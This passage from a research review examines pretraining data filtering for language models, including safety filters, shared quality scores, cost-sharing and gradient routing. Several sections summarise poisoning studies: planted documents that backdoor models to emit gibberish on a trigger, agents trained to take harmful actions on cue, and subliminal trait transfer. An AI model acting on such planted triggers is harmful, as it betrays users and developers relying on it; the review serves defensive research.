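One of those very large models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. According to the Reuters story *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the environments it used for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

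*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws and the released model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents.

| Model | Exploiting software flaws | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | not given |
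| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | not given |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking. This may be because exploiting a flaw depends largely on general programming skill, which Moonshot tried to preserve. Someone who wants the open model with the strongest hacking skills could also choose DeepSeek's, so one company's filter gives limited protection.

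Ordinary coding ability remained high. The released model's Terminal-Bench score was within a point of the 66.4% that Constantin gives for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. However, measuring how the cuts affected coding requires comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro, and Constantin gives a coding score for only one of them.

It is equally unclear how much the cuts harm defensive work. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software. But finding a flaw to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to attack, so the cuts could plausibly weaken both. A comparison that tests only exploitation can't show how much defensive ability is lost.

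It is also doubtful whether this was mainly a pretraining filter. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as K3 and different mainly in its later training. If so, the model kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining, and the cuts could only limit what later training added. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text from 40% of the way through pretraining was about ten times less effective than filtering it from the beginning. The modest effect on Kimi's hacking score is therefore weak evidence about what a filter could achieve if a developer applied it from the start.

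### Reuse across models

At least one large developer has reused its safety filters. OpenAI developed filters for GPT-4o that remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from pretraining data. It reported in the 2025 gpt-oss model card that it had used them again for gpt-oss, two models with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Anyone can download and modify the gpt-oss models, while OpenAI keeps GPT-4o on its own servers.

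The case for filtering differs between these two kinds of model because a company can also screen questions and answers when it runs a model on its own servers, but not when others download the model. A single cutoff for both may be too strict for the hosted model or too loose for the open one. Outsiders can't tell which, because developers have published little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found no precise account in several companies' statements on filtering harmful text of what the companies had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result.

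Evo 2, a family of models trained on DNA sequences instead of text, shows how broad such an exclusion can be. Its developers, led by the Arc Institute, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) to keep an openly available model from helping someone design a virus that infects people. As intended, the models did poorly on the proteins of human viruses.

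This rule is easy to apply because it depends only on a virus's host, but it can't separate dangerous viruses from harmless ones, so it excludes viruses of tomatoes and mushrooms along with influenza. A vaccine researcher predicting how a flu virus might mutate also needs the knowledge that the developers removed. The excluded genomes are the target distribution for such researchers, so a better classifier wouldn't resolve the conflict between their needs and removing dangerous knowledge.

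### Should a small model use the same filter?

The disagreement over a shared safety filter is mostly about how to weigh safety against usefulness for each model. One can write a model's risk as

risk = lost usefulness + b × hazardous capability

where b measures how much harm the capability could do in that model. This has the same form as the risk in LARP's fraud experiment, where users gave different weights to accuracy and equal treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter costs every model 0.02 in usefulness and reduces its hazardous capability from 1 to 0.1. Let b be 1 for a large model and 0.01 for a small one.

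| | Risk with no filter | Risk with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Small model | 0.010 | 0.021 |

The filter is worth using for any model with b above about 0.022. The small model's b is below that threshold, so it does best with no filter, and applying the large model's filter raises its risk by 0.011.

LARP's rule of minimizing the worst-case risk would favor the filter here, because the large model has the higher risk with or without it. When risk was measured as prediction loss, the small model determined the choice instead.

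The average increase in risk from making all models share one filtering choice depends on how many models of each kind there are. Without the filter, the large model's risk is 0.88 higher than it needs to be. If we measure the increase as a difference, leaving out the filter gives the lower average only when there are more than 80 small models for each large one. If we measure it relative to each model's lowest risk, seven small models are enough, because the filter more than doubles the small model's risk, while leaving it out raises the large model's about eightfold.

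Uncertainty about b is a reason to share the filter. A provider who publishes a corpus doesn't know who will train on it, and someone could use a corpus meant for small models to train a large one. Developers may also misjudge what a small model can do, especially if someone later trains it further or connects it to a search engine. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't recall them to correct the mistake.

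However, a small model may have little dangerous knowledge to remove. Anthropic's unfiltered model, which Chen and colleagues describe only as medium-sized, scored less than nine points above guessing on the weapons questions. If a clinic runs a small model on its own computers, the shared filter could remove useful information on infectious diseases without making anyone much safer. The filter also prevents little harm if a larger unfiltered model is freely available.

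A small model may lose more or less usefulness than a large one. Rathi and Radford's results with strict cutoffs suggest that it would lose more on subjects close to the removed text. It might gain on distant subjects. Mohri and colleagues' simple predictor can store only a limited number of patterns, so removing one subject would leave more room for the others. No study has tested this for safety filters.

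No study has measured how much models lose when the same safety filter is used across model sizes. O'Brien and colleagues trained only 6.9-billion-parameter models, and Chen and colleagues reported results for a single size. Rathi and Radford come closest, since they trained models with and without filters at every size. If a model is harmless enough to need no filter, the difference in biology performance between its filtered and unfiltered versions is the loss from sharing the filter. But they tested exam questions only at 1.8 billion parameters, because smaller models knew too little medicine even without a filter, and medicine is only a stand-in for knowledge dangerous enough to justify filtering.

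A developer could also start from a shared filtered model and add the missing subject later. Rathi and Radford propose this for closed models, with a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. They expect retraining to be fairly efficient for the developer, though still expensive for an attacker. The same method could restore the filtered knowledge for a virology laboratory or a clinic, but only if someone supplies the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents their filter had removed.

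## Harmful data placed on purpose

Unlike most people who write bad web pages, someone who poisons a corpus is trying to change how a language model behaves, and can choose what to plant after studying the corpus and any filter its provider has published. Huber's model fits this case poorly because it treats bad documents as independent draws from a distribution fixed in advance and measures the threat by ε, their share of the data. A single ε also can't represent harm to one model but not to another trained on the same text.

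### An adversary who sees the data

For normal data and a small ε, the median's largest possible error is about 1.25ε standard deviations under Huber's model. It doubles to about 2.5ε under strong contamination, where the adversary sees the sample and can replace good observations.

The extra error comes from replacing observations rather than from seeing them. An adversary who had to choose the changes before seeing the data could still move the lowest ε fraction of the distribution far to the right, and the median would end up at the same point as it would with an adversary who saw the data first, apart from sampling error.

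*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) studies how much seeing the sample helps an adversary in general. It calls an adversary adaptive if it sees the sample before choosing its changes and oblivious if it must choose them beforehand. Seeing the sample can help an adversary greatly against a badly designed procedure. Suppose a procedure reports whether the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses is divisible by 100, and the adversary may alter 1% of the tosses. An oblivious adversary can make the coin slightly unfair, but the chance of a "yes" stays near 1 in 100. An adaptive adversary can count the heads, change at most 50 tosses and get a "yes" every time.

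Sensible procedures are usually less fragile. Statistical query algorithms use the data only through approximate averages, such as the share of values below some cutoff. Blanc's team proved that adaptive adversaries have almost no advantage against these algorithms. As far as the team knew, every algorithm proved robust to adversarial noise could be written this way.

For adversaries who only add data, Blanc and colleagues proved a similar result for all algorithms, if the user collects a larger sample and runs the algorithm on a random part of it. The adversary then has to corrupt the whole sample without knowing which part the algorithm will use. The add-only case is close to web poisoning, because someone who publishes pages can add text to a crawl but can rarely delete other people's text.

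In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) extended the result to adversaries who delete or replace data. But the larger sample must grow with the fourth power of the number of examples the algorithm uses. Ignoring constants, and allowing a 10% difference in the algorithm's behaviour, the 200 billion documents in the DataComp-LM pool would protect a training set of only about 80 documents against an adversary who deletes text.

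Better proofs may lower that requirement but can't remove it. For example, 1,000 observations can be enough to test whether the centre of a normal distribution is zero against an oblivious adversary, but the same test needs about 10,000 against an adaptive one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Blanc and Valiant also cite a 2025 counterexample with infinitely many possible values, in which no finite sample is enough against an adaptive adversary who adds data.

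Minchev and colleagues don't need these equivalence results for Huber estimators, because the 2026 version of their theorem already assumes strong contamination. The theorem also holds for every choice of bad data, including data chosen by an attacker who has studied the corpus and knows the filter's cutoff. The part of the bound due to contamination is of order ε², but there is a problem with what ε measures.

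### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter at each size, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the number of tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the data and trained every combination three times.

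The planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase, the trigger, appeared in its input, and to leave it unchanged otherwise. This is called a backdoor. The team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

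The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table converts this into ε, the fraction of documents that are bad, and compares it with LARP's bound for normal data, which is of order ε² + 1/n. If k of n documents are bad, ε² equals k²/n², so contamination adds more to the bound than sampling error only when k exceeds √n. The last column gives √n, assuming that all documents are as long as the average planted one.

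| Parameters | Training tokens | ε with 250 planted documents | ε² | Planted documents at which ε² equals 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,700 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4,900 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 9,100 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 12,400 |

The number of documents needed was somewhere between 100 and 250 at all four model sizes, even though by this standard 250 documents are negligible for every model, and more so for the larger ones.

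Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. It also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success of a given number of planted ones. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The team didn't test whether its backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

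*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of poison, and its results fit the pattern only partly. The experiment planted claims that favoured one company over a competitor, then measured how often models assigned a higher probability to the favourable version of a new statement. A model with 65 million parameters, trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, moved 9.5 percentage points towards the favoured company. One with 709 million parameters, trained on about 284,000, moved 11.1 points, although the planted share of its data, ε, was a tenth as large. But in another pair, with 500,000 to 600,000 planted tokens each, the smaller model moved 16.0 points and the larger one 11.2. In both pairs, the number of planted tokens predicts the effect better than their share does, but it doesn't determine the effect.

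### Rare inputs and average error

LARP's bound is consistent with these experiments because it limits the error of a single estimate of a mean, whereas a backdoor strongly affects a few inputs. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every million prompts and raises the model's loss on those prompts from 3 to 10. The average loss rises by 0.000007, which no ordinary evaluation would detect. Anyone whose prompt contains the trigger still gets gibberish, and an attacker may be able to choose whose prompts contain it.

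Bad data can also make up most of the training data for the inputs that matter. If a phrase appears in 10 ordinary documents and 250 planted ones, 96% of the documents that contain it come from the attacker. This is far above Huber's limit of one half, and adding a billion documents without the phrase doesn't lower that share. Adding clean data does dilute planted claims about a well-known company, because many ordinary documents also discuss the company.

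Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that when the loss varies smoothly with ε, a small amount of poison raises the average loss on clean data in proportion to ε². This is because the poison shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss is flat at its minimum, so doubling the shift quadruples the increase in loss.

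In their own pretraining runs, the measured harm didn't follow this rule but grew with other powers of ε, which changed with model size and training length. To explain this, they solved a simpler model in which a few examples carry much of the signal. In one setting of that model, the harm is proportional to ε when every feature has plenty of clean examples, and to √ε when each has only a few. With ε = 0.00016%, ε² is 2.6 × 10⁻¹², ε is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and √ε is 1.3 × 10⁻³, before multiplying by constants that may differ between the three rules.

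The √ε case resembles a backdoor. A planted example outweighs the few clean ones for the same feature and leaves other features untouched, so ε determines how many features are wrong but not how wrong each one is. However, Halder and colleagues measured average quality with much larger shares of poison, and warn that their fitted law may not extend to very small shares.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 600 questions about birds, all from a user called Michael, with answers that used obsolete 19th-century names. The model then answered Michael's other questions in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. When the team added 20,000 similar questions from other users with modern answers, the share of examples with obsolete names fell from 100% to 2.9%, but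 the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%. The model rarely used the style for anyone else.

Their explanation is that the first dataset doesn't show the model whether the old names go with Michael or with questions about birds, while the modern answers do. In a similar test, examples of cheating on tasks raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when the model was given the instruction that had accompanied the cheating.

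These were fine-tuning experiments, and nobody has shown the effect in pretraining. If it occurs there, two filters that let through the same planted documents could still produce different models because they keep different clean text. Clarke and colleagues therefore warn against inspecting or filtering a dataset in isolation from the data a developer will combine it with.

### Unequal harm from one corpus

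Souly's team gave each model its own dataset with 250 planted documents, but models that share a corpus may train on very different numbers of them. Suppose a provider publishes 260 billion tokens that include 250 planted documents. A developer who trains a 13-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus uses all 250. Another who trains a 600-million-parameter model on a random 12 billion tokens uses about 12, far fewer than the 100 that failed to implant a backdoor in the experiments. Both training sets have the same ε and went through the same filter, but only the larger model is likely to acquire the backdoor.

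Size also seems to matter when the number of planted documents is the same. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three sizes of model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. They then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted text was meant to make the agent take a harmful action in circumstances the attacker chose. An attack counted as successful if the agent took that action at least once in 32 attempts.

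| Parameters | Successful attacks after all training |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

The clean training hardly weakened the backdoor in the largest model. With a different trigger, the attack succeeded much less often, but its success rate again rose with model size, from 2.1% to 10.5%. The planted share of 0.1% was about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as much as in Souly's experiments. When Hu and colleagues reduced the planted data to 500,000 tokens, the largest model still took the harmful action in some tests.

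In LARP's terms, the large model is the fragile learner here. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments with shuffled words, by contrast, recognisable junk harmed the small model most. A provider who loosens a filter because large models tolerate such junk may therefore let in other text that harms them.

Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal the mistake. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Nearly all studies that compare pretraining filters use such scores or average loss, so two filters could look equally good even if only one had stopped an attack.

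Larger models aren't always more vulnerable, though. In Graf's experiment with companies, a 0.1% share of planted text had about the same effect at every model size before fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the effect was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest. Graf and colleagues used smaller models than Hu's team did, and they tested a mild preference that clean text can counter. Either difference might explain why the results disagree.

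### Text that affects only related models

Some data can change one model while leaving another almost untouched. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then starts to name the cat as its favourite animal.

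The lists contain nothing about cats, so a filter that checks them one by one has nothing to detect. Cloud's team found the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theoretical explanation: if both models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved.

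Later work weakens the claim that student and teacher must be related, but still finds that relatedness matters. Tang and colleagues compared students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When student and teacher were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the chosen animal more than every control did, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When student and teacher differed in starting weights and training data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. The effect also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures.

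*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. A student that started as a copy of its Qwen teacher named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same numbers did so in a few percent. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a test of the signal in number lists worked between two variants of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model but not across model families.

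Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA), and that it usually faded when the instructions in the test differed from those in training. Tang's team did observe it when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model.

All of this work concerns fine-tuning. A model that starts pretraining from random weights isn't closely related to any model whose text is in the corpus, so it would probably show at most the weak version of the effect. A developer who continues pretraining an existing model on text from a closely related model has more reason to worry.

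A filter based on where text came from could remove that text, but a shared filter would have to remove more of the corpus than a per-model one. Suppose five developers use the same corpus, and models related to each developer's model generated a different 2% of it. A per-model filter would remove 2%, while a shared filter that protects all five models would have to remove 10%. In LARP's two-part bound, the part of the error that depends on data volume would then rise by 5.4% instead of 1.0%. This conflict doesn't depend on a document's quality, since the same list of numbers is harmless to four of the models.

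### One filter or five

When an attack threatens several models, sharing a filter also affects how many of them fail together. Suppose a filter misses a given attack with probability 0.1, and five models either share one such filter or each have their own, with the five filters failing independently. The last column of the table shows an intermediate case, in which 5% of attacks pass all five filters because of a shared weakness, and the filters otherwise fail independently at a rate that keeps each one's total miss rate at 10%.

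| | One shared filter | Five independent filters | Five filters with a common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model exposed | 90% | 59% | 72.5% |
| At least one exposed | 10% | 41% | 27.5% |
| All five exposed | 10% | 0.001% | 5% |
| Average number exposed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each model faces the same risk in all three cases, so sharing a filter doesn't change the average risk. The better choice depends on the kind of harm. If an attacker needs to compromise only one model, five separate filters provide more chances to succeed. If people rely on the other models when one fails, or use one model to check another's work, a simultaneous failure of all five is much worse. LARP's criterion is the outcome for the worst-off model, which favors the shared filter because at least one model is exposed in 10% of attacks, compared with 41% for separate filters. This criterion doesn't measure whether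 the other four models are still safe.

Repeated attacks reduce the protection that separate filters offer. If an attacker makes ten different attempts instead of one, and each filter misses each attempt independently, the chance that all five models are exposed rises from 0.001% to 12%. With a shared filter, the chance rises from 10% to 65%.

The calculation assumes that a filter either stops or misses an attack as a whole, but a real attack consists of many documents. If each document passed or failed purely by chance, roughly the same share of a large batch would get past each filter, and having five filters would hardly help. Separate filters protect against joint failure only if they respond differently to whole types of attack.

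### How independent real filters are

Real filters share much of their input. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and all of those in DataComp-LM and FineWeb. Dolma 3 and DataComp-LM also use the same program to extract text from web pages, so planted text reaches the filters of both corpora or neither, depending on whether the program keeps it.

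The filters are meant to remove poor-quality pages, not attacks. Graf's team simulated planting text among readers' comments, without posting anything on real websites, and ran the resulting pages through Dolma 3's filters. Of the pages on which the planted text survived extraction, 5.5% passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The team doesn't consider this difference significant. So the pipeline removed most of the planted text, but apparently for the same reasons that it removes most ordinary pages.

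Quality filters apply similar rules, none of which concerns intent, so there is some reason to expect that they would often miss the same attacks. But the classifiers at the end of each pipeline can differ considerably. In the comparison by Mizrahi and colleagues, two classifiers each kept a tenth of the pool, and their selections overlapped by 32%. That is more than unrelated selections would overlap, but the classifiers could still make many different mistakes. The comparison used ordinary web pages, and no study has tested whether different pipelines miss the same planted documents.

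Some providers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which may fail in different ways than filtering does. Graf's team found that rewriting removed the signal from some kinds of planted text but left about two thirds of the planted false claims in place.

Publishing a filter also affects independence. Providers of open corpora release their data sources and code so that others can check and reuse them, but attackers can study them too. The 10% in the table is then not a fixed property of the filter. Graf and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain from this. A developer with an unpublished filter may be harder to target, but outsiders can't check whether that filter works.

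### Checking for planted text

A detector for planted text could discard much less good data than a quality filter. Suppose a corpus has 155 million documents, about the size of the 13-billion-parameter model's training set, and 250 of them are planted. A detector that flags 90% of the planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would remove 225 planted documents and about 155,000 good ones. Only 0.15% of the removed documents would be bad, which is very poor by the standards of LARP's image experiments, but the detector would remove only about 0.1% of the corpus.

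The 25 planted documents that remain are well below the 100 that failed in Souly's experiments, though more would remain if an attacker planted more. Models of every size could share such a detector without noticeably losing accuracy, so there is almost no conflict between models that need more data and models that need cleaner data. However, all the models that share the detector could still fail together if it misses an attack.

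It is uncertain whether anyone can build a detector this good. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned datasets that combine several kinds of media, such as images and text. The filter automatically sets how much data to remove. In a test where half the examples were poisoned, it removed half the data and caught 92% of the poison. A simpler filter, given the true share of poison, also removed half the data but caught only 51%, about what random deletion would catch. A filter therefore needs a way to recognise the bad examples even when ε is known. TraceGuard can also miss small sets of poisoned examples, and 250 documents in 155 million would be an extremely small set.

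Defenders have an advantage that the strong contamination model leaves out. In that model, the adversary acts last, after seeing the sample. In practice, as Anthropic points out, an attacker has to choose the planted text before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. A provider can search an old crawl for new kinds of attack and publish a corrected version. But this doesn't fix models that developers have already trained on the earlier version, and there may be many such models if the corpus is popular.

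Each developer can also add its own check to the shared filter. If the shared filter misses 10% of attacks and each of five developers has an independent check that stops half of what remains, 5% of attacks reach any given model and 0.3% reach all five. About 9.7% reach at least one model, compared with 10% under the shared filter alone. The checks would have to work differently from the shared filter and from each other, because five copies of the same classifier would miss the same documents.

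## Sharing the scores and letting each model set its own cutoff

A private check added to a shared filter can only remove more documents. A developer who wants a looser filter needs the documents the provider would have discarded, along with their scores. Whether a provider should publish a finished selection or the scores behind it depends partly on which filtering step costs the most. The LARP paper's economic argument for sharing assumes that every new filter costs as much as the first.

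### Ten developers and one bill

Theorem 5.1 formalizes the condition that Minchev and colleagues give for their cost-splitting game. With k learners, sharing can benefit all of them if one filtering pass costs more than k/(k − 1) times the average loss. They write the cost of a pass over n documents as C × n^α, where C is a constant and α is at least 1 because a filter has to process every document.

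Suppose ten developers would lose an average of $50,000 each by sharing one filter. Sharing then saves the group money only if a filtering pass costs more than 10/9 × $50,000, or about $55,600. If a pass costs $60,000, ten separate filters cost $600,000. One shared filter costs $60,000 plus $500,000 in losses, so the group saves $40,000.

How developers split the bill matters when their losses are uneven. Suppose eight developers lose $50,000 each, one loses $20,000 and one loses $80,000. Under the rule in the proof, each developer pays in proportion to the cost of a filtering pass minus that developer's loss. The table compares this rule with an equal split of the $40,000 gain. A negative payment means the developer receives money.

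| Loss from sharing | Payment, proof's rule | Payment plus loss | Payment, equal split of the gain | Payment plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $24,000 | $44,000 | $36,000 | $56,000 |
| $50,000 | $6,000 | $56,000 | $6,000 | $56,000 |
| $80,000 | −$12,000 | $68,000 | −$24,000 | $56,000 |

Under the proof's rule, the last developer would be better off paying $60,000 for a private filter. The proof therefore works only if nobody loses more than the cost of a full pass. The theorem still holds because an equal split of the gain leaves everyone below $60,000.

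But the theorem compares only two arrangements, a single filter for everyone and a separate filter for each learner. In this example, a mixed arrangement is cheaper than both. If the developer with the $80,000 loss buys a private filter and the other nine keep the shared one, the nine bear $480,000 in total, or about $53,300 each.

### The cost of a second cutoff

A second filter can take less compute than the first. A filter has to score every document before it applies a cutoff, but the scores don't depend on the cutoff, so filters that differ only in their cutoffs can share them. In most of Minchev and colleagues' experiments, all the learners could have used the same scores.

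Suppose the ten developers buy one set of scores for $60,000, and applying a cutoff costs $100 each time. Agreeing on a common cutoff then saves them only $900 in total, so it is worthwhile only if their average loss is below $90. Minchev and colleagues' result that sharing is worthwhile for large enough datasets still holds, since applying a cutoff also takes longer on a larger dataset. But if applying a cutoff costs a millionth as much per document as scoring, and α is 1, the dataset has to be a million times larger to justify the same loss.

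O'Brien and colleagues published a breakdown of the computation their filter for hazardous biology used. The table shows the breakdown for the version that used a classifier in both phases of training.

| Step | FLOPs | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting labels from a large language model | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Generating synthetic examples | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
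| Running the classifier on the corpus | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.25% |
| Total | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

The weaker setup, which ran the classifier only in the final phase, used 0.61%. These figures leave out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors and uses very little computation. More than two thirds of the computation went into building the classifier, which a developer has to do only once.

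The team also trained models using two cutoffs on the same classifier's scores. In the final phase of training, a cutoff of 0.0105 removed 4.96% of documents, and a cutoff of 0.5 removed 2.02%. Changing the cutoff doesn't require scoring the corpus again.

Scoring a corpus takes the same amount of compute whichever model will train on it. For a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, the filter would use about 8% of the training compute instead of 0.83%. Sharing scores therefore saves a larger share of compute for small models.

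Finding the best cutoff can still take a lot of compute, because it may require training several models. In the DataDecide experiments, a trial run used about 2% as much compute as the larger run whose result it was meant to predict. Testing four cutoffs at that rate takes about 8% of the training compute, nearly ten times the share that O'Brien and colleagues used for their whole filter.

### Grading clusters instead of documents

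A large language model can judge a page in more detail than a small classifier, but running it on billions of pages takes too much compute. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of calls to the large model by grouping similar text. It converts passages into embeddings and arranges them in a tree of clusters, from broad to narrow. The large model then grades 100 random passages from a cluster on a scale from 0 to 5. The method keeps the whole cluster if the average grade is high enough and discards it if the average is low enough. Otherwise, it repeats the test on the smaller clusters inside.

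With this method, the large model graded fewer than 10% of the passages. The team trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. Filtering improved benchmark scores by a relative 1–5% over no filtering. The method beat the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which selects educational pages, at the two smaller sizes and roughly matched it at the largest. The two methods used grades from different large models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clustering.

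The saving is also smaller than the 10% suggests, because every passage needs an embedding. Grading a tenth of FineWeb, the largest corpus in the experiments at 5.85 billion documents, could still take hundreds of millions of calls. The grades are also less useful for choosing a new cutoff, because the method has only an average grade for each cluster it has accepted or rejected. A developer with a very different cutoff might have to pay for more grading to separate the good passages in a cluster from the bad ones.

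### Corpora with labels instead of a final cut

Some providers publish the scores with the corpus and let users choose which documents to keep. RedPajama-V2 did this in 2023 with precomputed quality measurements. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels its 23.6 billion documents, about 24 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, in 12 fields covering topic, type of page, complexity and quality. A developer can use a short database query to select only advanced medical pages, for instance.

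A 0.5-billion-parameter classifier, trained on the judgments of a 32-billion-parameter model, labelled the corpus. This took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or one hour for every 262,000 documents. If GPU time grows in proportion to model size, the larger model would have needed nearly 6 million hours.

At an assumed price of $2 per hour, the labels cost $180,000, well above the $55,600 threshold in the earlier example. Ten developers who would otherwise each label the corpus would therefore gain from sharing a finished filter. They would gain more from sharing the labels, which also saves nine labelling runs but lets each developer choose its own cutoff.

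The team used simple queries to select data, then compared it with the best open web datasets for particular subjects. The selected data did 14.3% better on code, 24.5% better on science and engineering, and 8.6% better on medicine, but 8.0% worse on mathematics. General labels can therefore compete with pipelines built for one subject, though not in every case.

With these labels, a user can change how strict the filter is, apply different cutoffs to different topics, or repeat the best documents. In LARP's terms, the price of sharing is zero if the only alternatives are other cutoffs on the same labels, because each learner can use its own best cutoff. The price is above zero if a learner would do better with a filter that the labels can't express.

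Users can't restore documents that the provider removed before labelling, such as the duplicates that Essential-Web leaves out. Users also all inherit the classifier's mistakes.

The main limitation of shared scores is that they reflect one idea of quality, whatever cutoff each model uses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tried two sets of grading instructions, one that favoured educational text and one that asked for general quality. Filtering with the educational instructions raised MMLU scores by an average of 4.5%, compared with 1.5% for the general ones. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, the general instructions did better, with a gain of 3.8% against 2.4%. A developer who wants to serve both purposes needs two sets of scores, because loosening the cutoff on the educational scores brings the selection closer to the unfiltered pool, not to the documents that the general instructions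 would favour.

### Several versions from one training run

Published scores make it easy to produce five selections of a corpus, but a developer who wants a model for each still has to train five models. This is especially a problem when the models should differ in only a few subjects, for example when the version for a vetted laboratory should cover virology but the public version should not.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to confine a network's knowledge of a subject to one part of the network. During training, a gradient shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these changes depending on the data. If virology papers update only a small group of parameters, a developer can later delete that group and remove much of the model's knowledge of virology.

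Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, the model made its predictions with those parameters switched off, so that it wouldn't learn to depend on them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.

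After the deletion, the model predicted general text as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. Filtering out biology articles instead slightly improved general performance, because more of the training went to other subjects. But filtering requires two training runs to produce a model with biology and one without, while this method needs only one.

It also works better when labels are missing. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the team left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the Spanish text. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. This is probably because, once the reserved parameters specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also mostly changes those parameters.

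*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds to every layer a small module for each subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module and only sometimes changes the rest of the network. Ordinary text trains the main network, occasionally with a random module switched on, so that the model works well with or without it.

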